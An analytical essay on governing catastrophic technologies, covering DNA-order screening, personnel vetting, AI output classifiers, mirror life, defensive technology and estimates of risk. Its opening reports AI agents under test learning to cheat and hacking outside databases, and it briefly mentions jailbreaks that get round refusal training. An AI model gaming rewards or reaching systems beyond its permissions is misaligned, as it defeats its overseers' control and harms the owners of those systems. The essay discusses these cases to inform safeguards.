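They apply this to the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into outside databases. On their account, the agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks in a poorly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards deliberately switched off. If that is right, much of the remedy is better training and security. But past scares are weaker evidence about a black ball. If a technology had already destroyed civilisation, nobody would be here to write about it, so people would see a record of manageable risks whether or not the urn contained a black ball.

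### Speed and the option to repeal

Anthropic added a filter against biological weapons to its models in mid-2025, without having to wait for a law, when tests suggested that the models were approaching a dangerous level of ability. Governments are slower, but they can act much faster than anyone could build universal surveillance. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, gave agencies 180 days to issue guidance on how they would apply it. Esvelt proposes that states require screening of all DNA orders as soon as a free screening system exists and, two years later, require every synthesis machine to have screening built in.

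Targeted safeguards are this fast partly because they address the part of a problem that somebody already controls. The American policy bars federal money for certain experiments, a step the executive could take by itself. Stopping the same experiments when they are privately funded would require further legislation, according to a footnote in the policy.

Amodei's case for narrow rules rests more on the possibility of error. A regulation can destroy economic value, and it binds people who doubt that the danger exists, some of whom may be right. Regulations also often backfire, particularly when the technology is changing quickly. He would therefore start with laws that make AI companies disclose what they know about their models' risks, and write stricter rules once the evidence shows what they should cover. He thinks the time for stricter rules may be approaching for biological weapons.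 He also argues that people who call for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them provoke a backlash that makes any measure harder to pass.

He favours narrow rules for now but sees a "decent chance" that much stronger action will eventually be necessary. His company, Anthropic, would bear some of the cost of stricter rules, so readers may want to discount his preference for light ones. He has also supported laws that bind Anthropic, however.

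Biologists have tried a reversible restriction before. When they learned to cut and splice genes in the 1970s, some feared they might create something dangerous, and they declared a moratorium on their own work. After a conference at Asilomar in 1975, they concluded that carefully chosen laboratory constructs posed no risk of spreading on their own. Esvelt cites the episode to show that his field can take precautions without giving up its benefits. The scientists could lift the moratorium when they learned more, so an unnecessary pause would only have delayed their work.

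Voluntary safeguards are even easier to undo than laws. Amodei worries that AI companies could cut costs by removing their filters, and that each would feel more pressure to do so once a competitor had. No single company can solve that problem voluntarily, which is one reason he expects governments will have to act.

### How three of the safeguards work

Somebody who wants to build a virus from its published genome needs DNA with the right sequence, and usually orders it from a specialised company. A company that screens its orders first checks that the customer and their institution are real and have permission to work with dangerous material. Software then compares the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If it finds a possible match, a human expert examines the order, because the software produces many false alarms. The company then asks what the DNA is for and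 whether the customer's institution has approved the work. It can send the DNA, refuse the order or, in a serious case, alert the authorities.

Screening DNA orders takes experts' time, which costs money, so a company that skips it can undercut one that does it. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that an industry group whose members screen orders voluntarily supplied about 80 per cent of the world market. Some laboratories can make their own DNA with benchtop machines. If such a machine stored its own screening criteria, somebody could extract them and work out how to avoid them, so Esvelt would allow a machine to run only when connected to an outside screening service. SecureDNA, a project he helped to found, encrypts each order before checking it, so the service can look for a match without learning a company's trade secrets.

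Screening DNA orders does not stop a scientist who already has the pathogen. Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, as Amodei recalls, and he would not have needed to buy any DNA. Vetting staff is the safeguard against people like him. In the American system for dangerous pathogens, a laboratory registers with the government and names everyone who will have access. The FBI then checks them for anything that legally disqualifies them, such as a serious criminal conviction. For the most dangerous pathogens, the laboratory's own assessment continues after people start work, partly through colleagues' reports of worrying changes in behaviour, and the laboratory can withdraw access at any point. The continuing checks matter because a clean record is weak evidence of what somebody may want to do in five years' time.

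Vetting is feasible because it covers few people. A check that wrongly flagged one person in a hundred would flag 100 people in a workforce of 10,000, few enough to investigate individually. The same check applied to the whole world would flag 80 million.

The newest of the three safeguards limits the biological help that AI models give. Anthropic trains Claude never to assist with biological weapons, but users can sometimes get round such training with cleverly worded requests called jailbreaks. A separate program called a classifier therefore checks the model's output and blocks anything that looks like help with a weapon. Amodei reports that the classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users in some of Anthropic's models.

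A filter strict enough to stop an attacker may also stop a vaccine developer, who asks many of the same questions. Vetted access is one way to tell them apart. The company confirms who the applicant is, where they work and why they need the information, then relaxes the filter for them on the topics their work requires. It keeps a record of what they ask and can end their access if the requests stop fitting the stated purpose.

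Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five users had hidden which country they were in while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz on these cases. Koblentz said that judging whether such research belongs to a weapons programme would take much more context, including the researcher's publications, institution and funding. An application for vetted access would ask for roughly the same information. The users' secrecy is suspicious, although a scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve might also hide their location. Wain-Hobson quotes another academic who worries that an AI company can decide for itself which research is dangerous and "just shut it down". Vetted access would let the company use that power more selectively, but the company would still hold it unless a public body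 set the criteria.

Amodei regards DNA screening as a complement to filters on AI, and the same reasoning applies to vetting. If each of the three safeguards let through one attempt in ten, and their failures were independent, an attacker who faced all three would succeed one time in a thousand, but few attackers would face all three. An insider may need neither a DNA company nor a chatbot, and somebody working outside any registered laboratory would not be vetted. Because the safeguards mostly cover different attackers, those who get past a weak one may not be stopped by the others.

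### Giving up mirror life in advance

Screening, vetting and filters are meant to keep a capability from people who would misuse it. Scientists could also agree never to create the capability, and the clearest attempt at this is the campaign against mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of its key sugars are right-handed. In a mirror organism, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Nobody has made one, and the most plausible first example is a bacterium.

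In December 2024 a group of scientists, 38 according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, published a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They included leading synthetic biologists, and several had once seen creating a mirror organism as a long-term goal of their field. Their own analysis persuaded them of the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

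The scientists argue that living things recognise one another largely by molecular shape, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants would probably fail to react properly to a mirror bacterium, which could cause lethal infections in many species. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect it, and most existing antibiotics would probably do little. It could digest fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria, but the scientists thought a sufficiently robust one might thrive anyway. Much of this is extrapolated from established biology, and some of it cannot be confirmed without making the organism. In 2024, the scientists judged that the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

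Giving up mirror organisms would mean losing very little, because nearly all the practical benefits come from mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce. The drug etelcalcetide, for example, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids and treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", according to United Nations University's summary of the Board's brief.

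By late 2026 the warning had wide support, but there were no binding worldwide rules. The UN brief, issued in March, recommended a global forum to develop rules, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary moratorium. The American policy of July, which came about 19 months after the article in *Science*, classed creating mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal money may not support. Scientists and policymakers met again in Singapore at the end of September. Many of the restrictions work through funding, so they don't cover privately funded research. The synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that making mirror life is a very bad idea, but Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, writes that preventing it is proving harder than one might think.

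Scientists mainly disagree about how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror bacterium, because the same techniques also produce useful molecules. *The Straits Times* article, whose authors co-hosted the Singapore meeting, proposes scrutiny that increases as research combines more of the necessary capabilities. Scientists may also be getting closer to being able to build such a bacterium. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, assembled from non-living components, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell is not mirror life, but it shows that scientists are learning to put such components together.

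This case gives considerable encouragement to supporters of targeted safeguards. In the terms of Bostrom's urn, scientists recognised that a ball might be black and warned others before anyone drew it. They had years to act and knew exactly what to give up.

But mirror life also counts against Amodei's argument for adapting the rules as evidence comes in. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach would give little protection here. There are few reliable warning signs, and the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible, so strong rules adopted only after proof of danger could come too late. The paper also concludes that lasting prevention requires cooperation with China and other scientific powers, because a mirror organism made in any country could cause a global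 catastrophe. Even a ban on something almost nobody wants may therefore depend on a little of the global governance that reformers call for, though only for a single purpose, and each state would give up little.

### The danger that is not on the list

Bostrom raises the most serious objection to relying on targeted safeguards, which is that a list of named dangers omits any that nobody has foreseen. Mirror life is on the list because experts happened to recognise the problem in time. A similar list from 1930 would hardly have included the atomic bomb.

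Supporters of targeted safeguards reply that a narrow rule doesn't have to name every danger it covers. Esvelt would ask whether a proposed experiment could allow a nucleic acid (DNA or RNA) to spread exponentially across much of the world, and whether it could increase the harm done by one that already spreads. The first question would cover a mirror bacterium, although he published it two years before the warning about such bacteria in *Science*. The American policy works similarly. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that it replaced rules built around a limited list of pathogens with rules about the possible consequences of research. It covers seven outcomes, such as making an organism spread more easily or resist treatment.

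Screening can also cover dangers that the public doesn't know about. In Esvelt's scheme, a scientist who discovered one would tell only the people who maintain the screening database. They would add the sequence along with many harmless but plausible decoys, so that anyone who studied the database could not tell which entry was the real threat. Screening would then apply to a newly discovered virus as it does to a known one, because an attacker would still need its DNA.

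Esvelt also proposes making institutions liable for catastrophes that their research enables, above a threshold such as ten million deaths, and requiring them to insure against that liability. Insurers would have a financial reason to look for dangers that no regulator had listed. He would also have intelligence agencies monitor links between extremist groups that would welcome mass death and people with the skills to build a pandemic virus. This is preventive policing, but of a small group, and it could sometimes catch a plot whose method nobody had anticipated.

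These replies work well for a new danger in a familiar field, but less well when nobody can recognise the danger even when asked to look for it. Under the American policy, the lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal could produce one of the seven outcomes. An independent body reviews the proposals flagged this way and may audit up to a quarter of the rest. A scientist who has no idea that an experiment could go catastrophically wrong will honestly answer no, and an auditor who knows the same science may well agree.

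For dangers outside biology and AI, supporters of targeted safeguards argue instead that nobody can write a good rule yet. Amodei makes the general point that stronger action needs "enough specificity about the danger to formulate rules" that could address it. A government that acts earlier will impose burdens without knowing whether they provide any protection. Reformers could answer that governments can build a general capacity for policing or governance without first identifying a specific danger.

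## The case for defensive technology

An air filter can remove a virus that no scientist has identified, whoever released it. Supporters of defensive technology hope that making attacks fail in this way can protect society from dangers that no targeted safeguard covers, without the surveillance that systemic reform would require. Whether this can work depends on the balance between attack and defence, meaning how much effort it takes to cause harm compared with preventing it.

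### Protection before danger

In 2002 Bostrom proposed a principle of *differential technological development*, which he restates in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Under this principle, people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce such threats. For example, he would discourage forms of geoengineering that let one person drastically alter the climate, and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways to detect secret weapons programmes.

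The principle applies even if people will eventually build everything that can be built, because the order still matters. Ideally, each protective technology would arrive before the danger it protects against. If that is impossible, a short gap is better than a long one. Suppose a dangerous technology carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe every month until a defence is ready. The total chance is about 45 per cent over a gap of five years and about 11 per cent over a gap of one year.

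Scientists often say that if they don't develop something, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that a scientist's work nearly always changes the timing of a discovery, at least slightly. If it didn't, the work would be a waste of time and money anyway.

Protective technologies are harder to identify. Bostrom suggests imagining elastic bands between some of the balls in the urn, so that pulling out one drags others along. Faster DNA synthesis might help a laboratory make a vaccine, but it would also help someone trying to make a virus. Air filters and masks are easier to classify, since it's hard to see how they would help anyone start a pandemic.

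### Buterin's programme

In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, builds a broader programme on a similar idea. He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin is enthusiastic about technology in general and thinks that even a decade's delay does great harm, but he doesn't trust the profit motive to lead it in the right direction. London's air became cleaner after the Great Smog of 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering, because people set out to solve those problems. Solar panels became cheap after decades in which concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund them.

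These successes are encouraging about slow problems like those in Bostrom's Type-2b category, where many small harms add up, but they are much weaker evidence about a black ball that destroys cities within weeks of its discovery. Societies could take generations to deal with smog because it killed people without destroying civilisation.

In an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Buterin explained his four categories of defence. Two concern the physical world. Large-scale physical defence includes conventional military protection, but he is wary of weapons research because a weapon built for one war may be used in a very different one. He prefers technologies that help people survive, such as local solar power and food production. Biodefence protects against disease. The other two categories concern information. Cyberdefence protects computers from hacking, and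 "info defence" helps people recognise scams and falsehoods. His favourite example of info defence is Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts and uses a published algorithm to decide which corrections appear.

*d/acc* (2025) argues that defence and decentralisation support each other. Where attacking is easy, people face repeated catastrophes until somebody offers to protect them and then stays in power permanently. Free societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. The paper therefore favours building tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys" are in charge.

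This is also his objection to Bostrom's "freedom tag", which he cites as an example of extreme centralised control. Buterin thinks central authorities are often dangerous themselves. He argues that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, a claim that remains disputed, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. He also fears that AI would remove a limit on tyranny. A ruler who relies on human officials can watch only so many people, but automated surveillance might let a board of five control a whole country. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint about plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best.

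He once asked his followers on three platforms what should happen to a technology too dangerous to let everyone use. They overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, whoever held it. People who follow the founder of a decentralised currency are not a fair sample of the public, but the result suggests that some enthusiasts for technology would accept restraint more readily than central control.

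### Clean air against an engineered plague

Buterin asked 80,000 Hours' listeners to imagine that somebody releases a "super plague" that kills 45 per cent of the people it infects. It has a long incubation period and a basic reproduction number (R0) of 18, meaning that each infected person would infect 18 others in a population with no immunity. An outbreak dies out when each case causes, on average, fewer than one new case.

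In his account, early detection comes first. Laboratories look for unusual pathogens in wastewater, and volunteers search social media for clusters of people who say they feel ill. If many groups can do this with open tools, no government can easily hide an outbreak. Wastewater testing is more important when a disease has a long incubation period, because social media would reveal little while most infected people still felt well.

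Clean air then slows the spread. Most transmission of airborne diseases happens indoors, where viruses can float for an hour. With good filters or ultraviolet light, Buterin says, a room might be clear of them in about a minute. He thinks this could reduce R0 from 18 to 9 or less without anyone changing their behaviour.

If a moderately contagious disease had an R0 of 1.8, halving transmission with clean air alone would bring it down to 0.9 and the outbreak would die out. The super plague would still spread explosively, because its reproduction number would only fall to nine. Starting from one case, it would take a little over six rounds of infection to produce a million new cases in a single round, compared with nearly five without clean air.

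Other defences would have to stop the remaining spread. *d/acc* describes a milder pandemic in 2042, in which 60 per cent of people wear a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. Together with filtered air, this is enough to end the outbreak. Even if the same precautions completely prevented those 60 per cent from catching or spreading the super plague, each case would still infect 3.6 others, or 40 per cent of nine. A vaccine would then have to prevent about 72 per cent of the remaining infections to stop the outbreak, and it would have to arrive very quickly. Buterin hopes that laboratories could go from detecting a virus to manufacturing a vaccine within days, perhaps as a nasal spray that people could give themselves.

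Unlike screening DNA orders, these measures would also work against a natural pandemic or a pathogen made by a government. They would do less against a disease that spreads through food, insects or sexual contact. Filters in buildings also wouldn't protect crops or wild animals, which a mirror bacterium might infect as well as people.

Defensive technologies are also cheap compared with universal surveillance. Buterin says that many useful measures need "zero authoritarianism" and at most $5 billion of government money, which is less than half a per cent of Bostrom's illustrative price for monitoring everyone for a year. But $5 billion is only about 60 cents per person worldwide, which could pay for a lot of research but not for an air filter in every room.

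Defence could also work alongside targeted safeguards. The restrictions Esvelt proposes on dangerous knowledge and DNA only need to last until the defences are ready, though nobody knows how long that will take.

### Finding the flaws first

In software, defenders can sometimes remove the weakness that an attacker needs. The Hugging Face incident showed that AI models can exploit flaws in real systems. A company that develops such a model can give the maintainers of important software access before anyone else. They can then find and fix many of the flaws in their code before attackers get a similar model.

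Early access protects only software that somebody maintains and users update. An old hospital machine whose manufacturer has closed will keep its flaws, and so will a router whose owner ignores updates. Publishing a repair can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and then target anyone who hasn't installed the repair. Better code also doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password.

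*d/acc* suggests making the owner or operator of equipment legally liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Owners would then have a reason to install fixes and replace machines that nobody maintains. But a hospital may not be able to afford new equipment, and no small firm could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Early access also conflicts with Buterin's wish to spread power widely, because someone must choose who counts as a defender. A large software company would probably qualify, but a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program might not. If a company makes that choice, it has the kind of central control that d/acc is supposed to avoid.

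### Which side gains from more investment?

A new tool may help both attackers and defenders, so the important question is which side gains more when both invest more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as investment grows.

A simple model shows why the answer might change over time. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and each side has the same probability *p* of finding any one of them, independently of the other. Defenders repair every flaw they find. The attackers are left with the flaws that they found and the defenders missed, which on average number 1,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*):

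| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can still use |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 90 |
| 50 per cent | 250 |
| 90 per cent | 90 |
| 99 per cent | about 10 |

At first, better tools help the attackers, because most of the flaws they find are new to the defenders. Once both sides find more than half the flaws, further improvement helps the defenders. But ten flaws that the defenders miss may still be plenty for an attacker who needs only one. The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add with almost every update.

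If attackers and defenders use the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which makes a head start more valuable. In the extreme case, where they find exactly the same ones, defenders who search first leave attackers no flaws to exploit.

Defence is gaining if attackers need more and more time and money to find a flaw they can still exploit, even as both sides' tools improve. This is a better measure of progress than the number of flaws defenders repair, which rises throughout the table, including the part where attackers are gaining. Investigators could also measure how long it takes most users to install a repair, since the flaw remains useful to attackers until then.

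In biology, the equivalent comparison is between the cost of making a pathogen spread more easily and the cost of stopping it again. Each measure that halves transmission cancels one doubling. Bringing an R0 of 18 below one would take five independent halvings, and every further doubling by an attacker would require another. An attacker needs to make each improvement only once, whereas defenders must install each new measure in millions of buildings. This is some reason to expect biological defence to scale worse than software defence, where a single repair can be copied to every user at almost no cost.

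### Mapping the technologies in advance

Developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones arrive requires some idea of what is coming. Ćirković argues that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and so concentrates on controlling dangerous technologies after they appear. Ćirković would rather identify those technologies in advance and avoid developing them.

He proposes a map of possible technologies like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows players what they must invent before they can build something else. He thinks technology can always be mapped because engineers develop it in explainable steps, usually from existing technologies. The map's users wouldn't need to know every detail, just as a good car mechanic can rely on knowing what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. Forecasters could build the map from patent analysis, expert surveys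 and computer simulations, combining the results with methods that allow for imprecise judgements. They could also include technologies that known physics allows but nobody can build yet.

Ćirković considers the objection that the space of possible technologies is far too complex. He answers that people have often been wrong to call something impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of distant stars, and Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concludes that sceptics have the burden of proof, but concedes that these examples don't show the problem is solvable. The examples are also a selective sample, since people remember confident claims of impossibility mainly when they turn out to be wrong.

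The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. H. G. Wells imagined nuclear war in a 1914 novel that partly inspired Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, so a good map might have marked the danger 19 years before Szilard had the idea. But Rutherford, who knew far more physics than Wells, was still dismissing nuclear energy in 1933, so whoever drew the map would have had to believe Wells instead.

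Attackers could also use a detailed map to decide where to look. Ćirković doesn't discuss this problem, which is most serious for the Type-1 dangers where a map would be most useful. The map's makers could keep the worst branches secret, but then they would face the difficulties with secrecy that Bostrom describes. A less detailed map might be safer and still useful. It could show that a field was approaching something dangerous, so that funders could pay for defences, without showing how to get there.

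Ćirković presents both the map and efforts to reduce the number of potential attackers as additions to Bostrom's proposals. He thinks repression creates some of those attackers. Defensive technology depends less on the map than bans do, because a funder can support clean air without knowing which virus will come next, while a government can't ban a line of research that nobody has identified.

### Fragility without an attacker

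Ćirković also cites David Manheim's *The fragile world hypothesis* (2020), a reply to Bostrom in which Manheim argues that complexity itself makes society vulnerable. On this view, a civilisation could be in danger even if the urn contained no black ball. In a modern city, for instance, water pumps, card payments and refrigerated warehouses all need electricity, and the power company may need those same services to make repairs. A failure in one of these systems can spread to the others without anyone intending harm.

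If this is right, policing and detecting attacks address only part of the problem, because there may be no attack to intercept. The remedy is to make failures smaller and recovery easier, for example with spare parts, stored food and local sources of power. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from disrupted supply chains rather than blast and radiation. Villages that could produce their own electricity and food would therefore survive many kinds of disaster, including some that began as accidents.

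But defensive technology can also add complexity. In the pandemic of 2042, people rely on air testers that need software updates, and on AI assistants that use data from thousands of devices to recommend safe venues. An attacker or a faulty update could disable much of this at once. Simple defences, such as stored masks and open windows, are safer in this respect because they work without a network or electricity.

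### Where attack may keep its advantage

Bostrom supports differential technological development but says it could not be a complete solution. Some protective technologies may be much harder to develop than the weapons they are meant to stop. Others may be impossible, so that attack keeps its advantage over defence even at "technological maturity", when people have nearly as much control over nature as they could ever achieve. He says nuclear weapons may already be such a case. If no defence is possible and people don't lose the ability to make the weapon, the world is permanently vulnerable to it.

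Even effective protection can destabilise relations between states. During the Cold War, hardened silos protected missiles from attack, but Bostrom points out that a country with enough of them might also be able to destroy its rival's forces in a first strike. The rival could therefore see silos built for defence as preparation for war.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can keep up if governments regulate AI only lightly. In that case, they expect companies to release powerful models that anyone can use, including people who want help with weapons. They are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, such as biological weapons, "appear much easier to weaponize than to defend against". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the world to build the means to halt advanced AI development.

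The super plague calculation gives Barnett and Scher's objection some support, since the pathogen would still spread fast despite clean air and widespread precautions. But the calculation doesn't show that such a pathogen is feasible, and the same measures would stop many less contagious ones. The objection is strongest against relying on defence alone, because defence would then have to succeed in every field where an attack could devastate civilisation. If there were five such fields and defence had an independent 90 per cent chance of succeeding in each, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of succeeding in all of them.

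The related objection that Buterin takes most seriously, from the AI safety community, is that defences may take decades to build while AI more capable than humans could be only a few years away. In *d/acc* he proposes legal liability rules and, if those proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received three signatures every week from major international bodies. Nobody could approve one machine without approving them all, which would make it harder to favour a particular country or company. He would exempt consumer devices, so the scheme wouldn't require anything like a freedom tag. But chipmakers would have to build in the signature check before the emergency, and governments would have to agree on who could sign.

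## How likely is a technology that targeted safeguards cannot contain?

A narrow rule may be enough to contain even an extremely dangerous technology if the technology depends on something governments can guard, such as a scarce material or a small group of specialists. The world needs systemic reform for technologies that governments cannot control in this way, not for every technology that is dangerous. Their ingredients might be in every house, they might spread faster than anyone could write a rule, or nobody might see them coming.

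Suppose one person puts the chance of a technology that could devastate civilisation this century at 40 per cent, but thinks safeguards could contain 19 out of 20 such technologies. Another puts the chance at 10 per cent, but thinks safeguards could contain only half. The first person's estimates imply a 2 per cent chance of a technology that safeguards could not contain, and the second person's imply a 5 per cent chance. The second person therefore has more than twice as much reason to support systemic reform, provided that reform would work, even though they think a devastating technology is much less likely.

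Bostrom warns against confidently rejecting the vulnerable world hypothesis, but how much this helps the case for systemic reform depends on what he means by devastation "by default". If the default includes every safeguard that governments could adopt without changing the present order, the hypothesis can be true only if some technology escapes them all. If it means only that nobody has acted yet, the hypothesis could be true even if a licensing rule were enough to contain the technology, and reform might not be needed. His advice to strengthen safeguards in the fields where such technologies seem most likely to appear fits the second reading better. On either reading, somebody who isn't confident that the hypothesis is false may still give it only a 20 per cent chance of being true.

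### The missing trend

The economist Robin Hanson admires Bostrom's work but doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that many people in the technology industry think small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs, computer hacking and other means. He says he has yet to see a data series that shows this trend for any of them.

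He quotes two other writers who share his doubts. Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg plotted an index of weapons' lethality, which rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, a Kalashnikov rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

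These observations are evidence against the idea that individuals are steadily becoming more dangerous, because a steady change should show up in the figures. They are much weaker evidence against the possibility of a sudden change. For example, no one could have predicted Hiroshima from a 1944 chart of the damage that a single bomb could do.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) includes a more formal extrapolation from past attacks, labelled "naive". Deaths from terrorism roughly follow a power law, so attacks become rarer by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the death toll. Earlier studies put that factor at about three for biological and chemical terrorism. The chance that an attack kills more than N people is then 1/√N, or about 14 in a million for five billion deaths. If there is one attack a year, and a tenth of attacks that kill more than five billion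 people lead to extinction, the annual risk of extinction is about 1.4 in a million. By the same formula, the chance of reaching Bostrom's threshold of roughly 1.2 billion deaths is about 0.3 per cent a century.

This extrapolates from attacks like those of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which caused more than a thousand casualties, to an attack about a million times larger. It also assumes that future attackers will have much the same tools as past ones. A black ball would make that assumption false, so the 0.3 per cent estimate applies only if nobody draws one.

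Civilisation's survival so far is only slightly more informative. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would have left plenty of historians to record it, so the absence of one since 1945 is evidence about the risk. But even if the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding such a disaster for 80 years would have been 45 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, the chance would have been less than 2 per cent, so a risk that high is much harder to reconcile with the record.

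Hanson is also wary of basing policy on extreme cases, and cites the legal maxim that bad cases make bad law. Some unlikely catastrophes call for more governance and others for less, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He doesn't conclude that governance should stay weak, but he would give priority to improving it, so that people could have more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

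### Whether ruin could come as a surprise

The scientist Michael Nielsen takes the possibility of an uncontainable technology more seriously in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, easily executed ways to cause immense destruction that are almost impossible to govern. The opposing view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life, but he now thinks many technology enthusiasts wrongly treat it as obvious.

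He argues that a dangerous possibility can look absurd until somebody understands the science behind it. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said that the atomic bomb would never go off, although he had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coating. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, because carbon dioxide puts out most fires. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release its oxygen, so an intense spark and a little extra oxygen might set a whole desert alight. The inhabitants would think this ridiculous until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and after that almost anyone could do it. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry,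 but his point doesn't depend on the exact details.

The real atomic bomb was closer to being easy to build than its price suggests. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000 as electricity, so energy isn't what makes the bomb expensive. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a crude bomb but refused to describe it because it was so simple. That method still required plutonium, so governments could rely on controlling the material.

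Nielsen argues that ruin could be easy to cause even though it has not happened by accident. Even over billions of years, chance produces only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules, while someone who understands the subject can look directly for the dangerous ones.

These arguments make a ruinous surprise conceivable, but they don't establish how probable it is. Nielsen designed the magnesium planet to be vulnerable, and for each expert who, like Leahy, wrongly dismissed a danger, there may be several who were right to dismiss one. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. He also thinks that people's opinions about it depend heavily on their training. Physicists have often seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, while economists may not have. A careful reader could put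 the chance of an uncontainable technology this century at 1 per cent or at 20 per cent, and these examples wouldn't show which estimate was closer.

Ćirković thinks Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look too random, and he answers Bostrom's appeal to luck by saying that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science. He argues that most inventions arrive in explicable steps. If he is right, complete surprises should be rare, and governments would usually have time to write a narrow rule.

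Bostrom's more refined version of the urn already allows for some of this. The urn is tubular, so some technologies can come out only after others. But he also replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors, all grabbing for "gold and glory, and citations", so one group may foresee a danger and hold back while another goes ahead.

The history of the atomic bomb fits both accounts. Szilard's idea came suddenly, but a bomb took another 12 years, largely because the materials were hard to make. In the "easy nukes" story, the idea is almost the whole technology, so there is no such delay. A technology that needs many steps usually gives governments something to control, so Ćirković's long series of steps is least likely in the cases that matter most here.

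### How many people would try

A technology that anyone can use is dangerous only if somebody wants to use it. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction, but he gives no data for this figure. As evidence that such people exist, he cites Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and, he thinks, would probably have used them. These cases are weak evidence of how many individuals would act alone, because members of a group may follow a leader into something they would never have attempted by themselves.

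Attacks that use biological research have been very rare. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018) reports the views of participants from more than 30 academic institutes in Switzerland. They knew of only one large-scale misuse of research, the anthrax letters of 2001, although the tools had been available for years. Most thought the danger very low compared with other criminal and terrorist threats, but one had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse, and another had turned down an international collaboration because of the risk.

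*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the EA Forum, draws a very different conclusion from the same rarity. It argues that biological terrorism has been rare and weak mostly because the technology was too difficult, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available.

We can't settle this disagreement by looking at the record. If the roughly 30,000 people who Esvelt thinks could assemble a virus were typical of humanity, and Bostrom's figure were right, the expected number of them who wanted to commit mass destruction would be 0.03. We should therefore expect decades with almost no attacks whether his figure is right or a hundred times too high. The difference would become obvious only if many millions of people had the means, and by then it would be too late to use the information.

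The number of willing attackers also depends on what the technology does. A terrorist who would destroy an enemy city might refuse to release a plague that would also kill his own supporters. Bostrom's figure is for people who would destroy a city, so the number who would release such a plague is probably smaller. But one such person would be enough, and if one person in a billion were willing, there would be about eight in the world.

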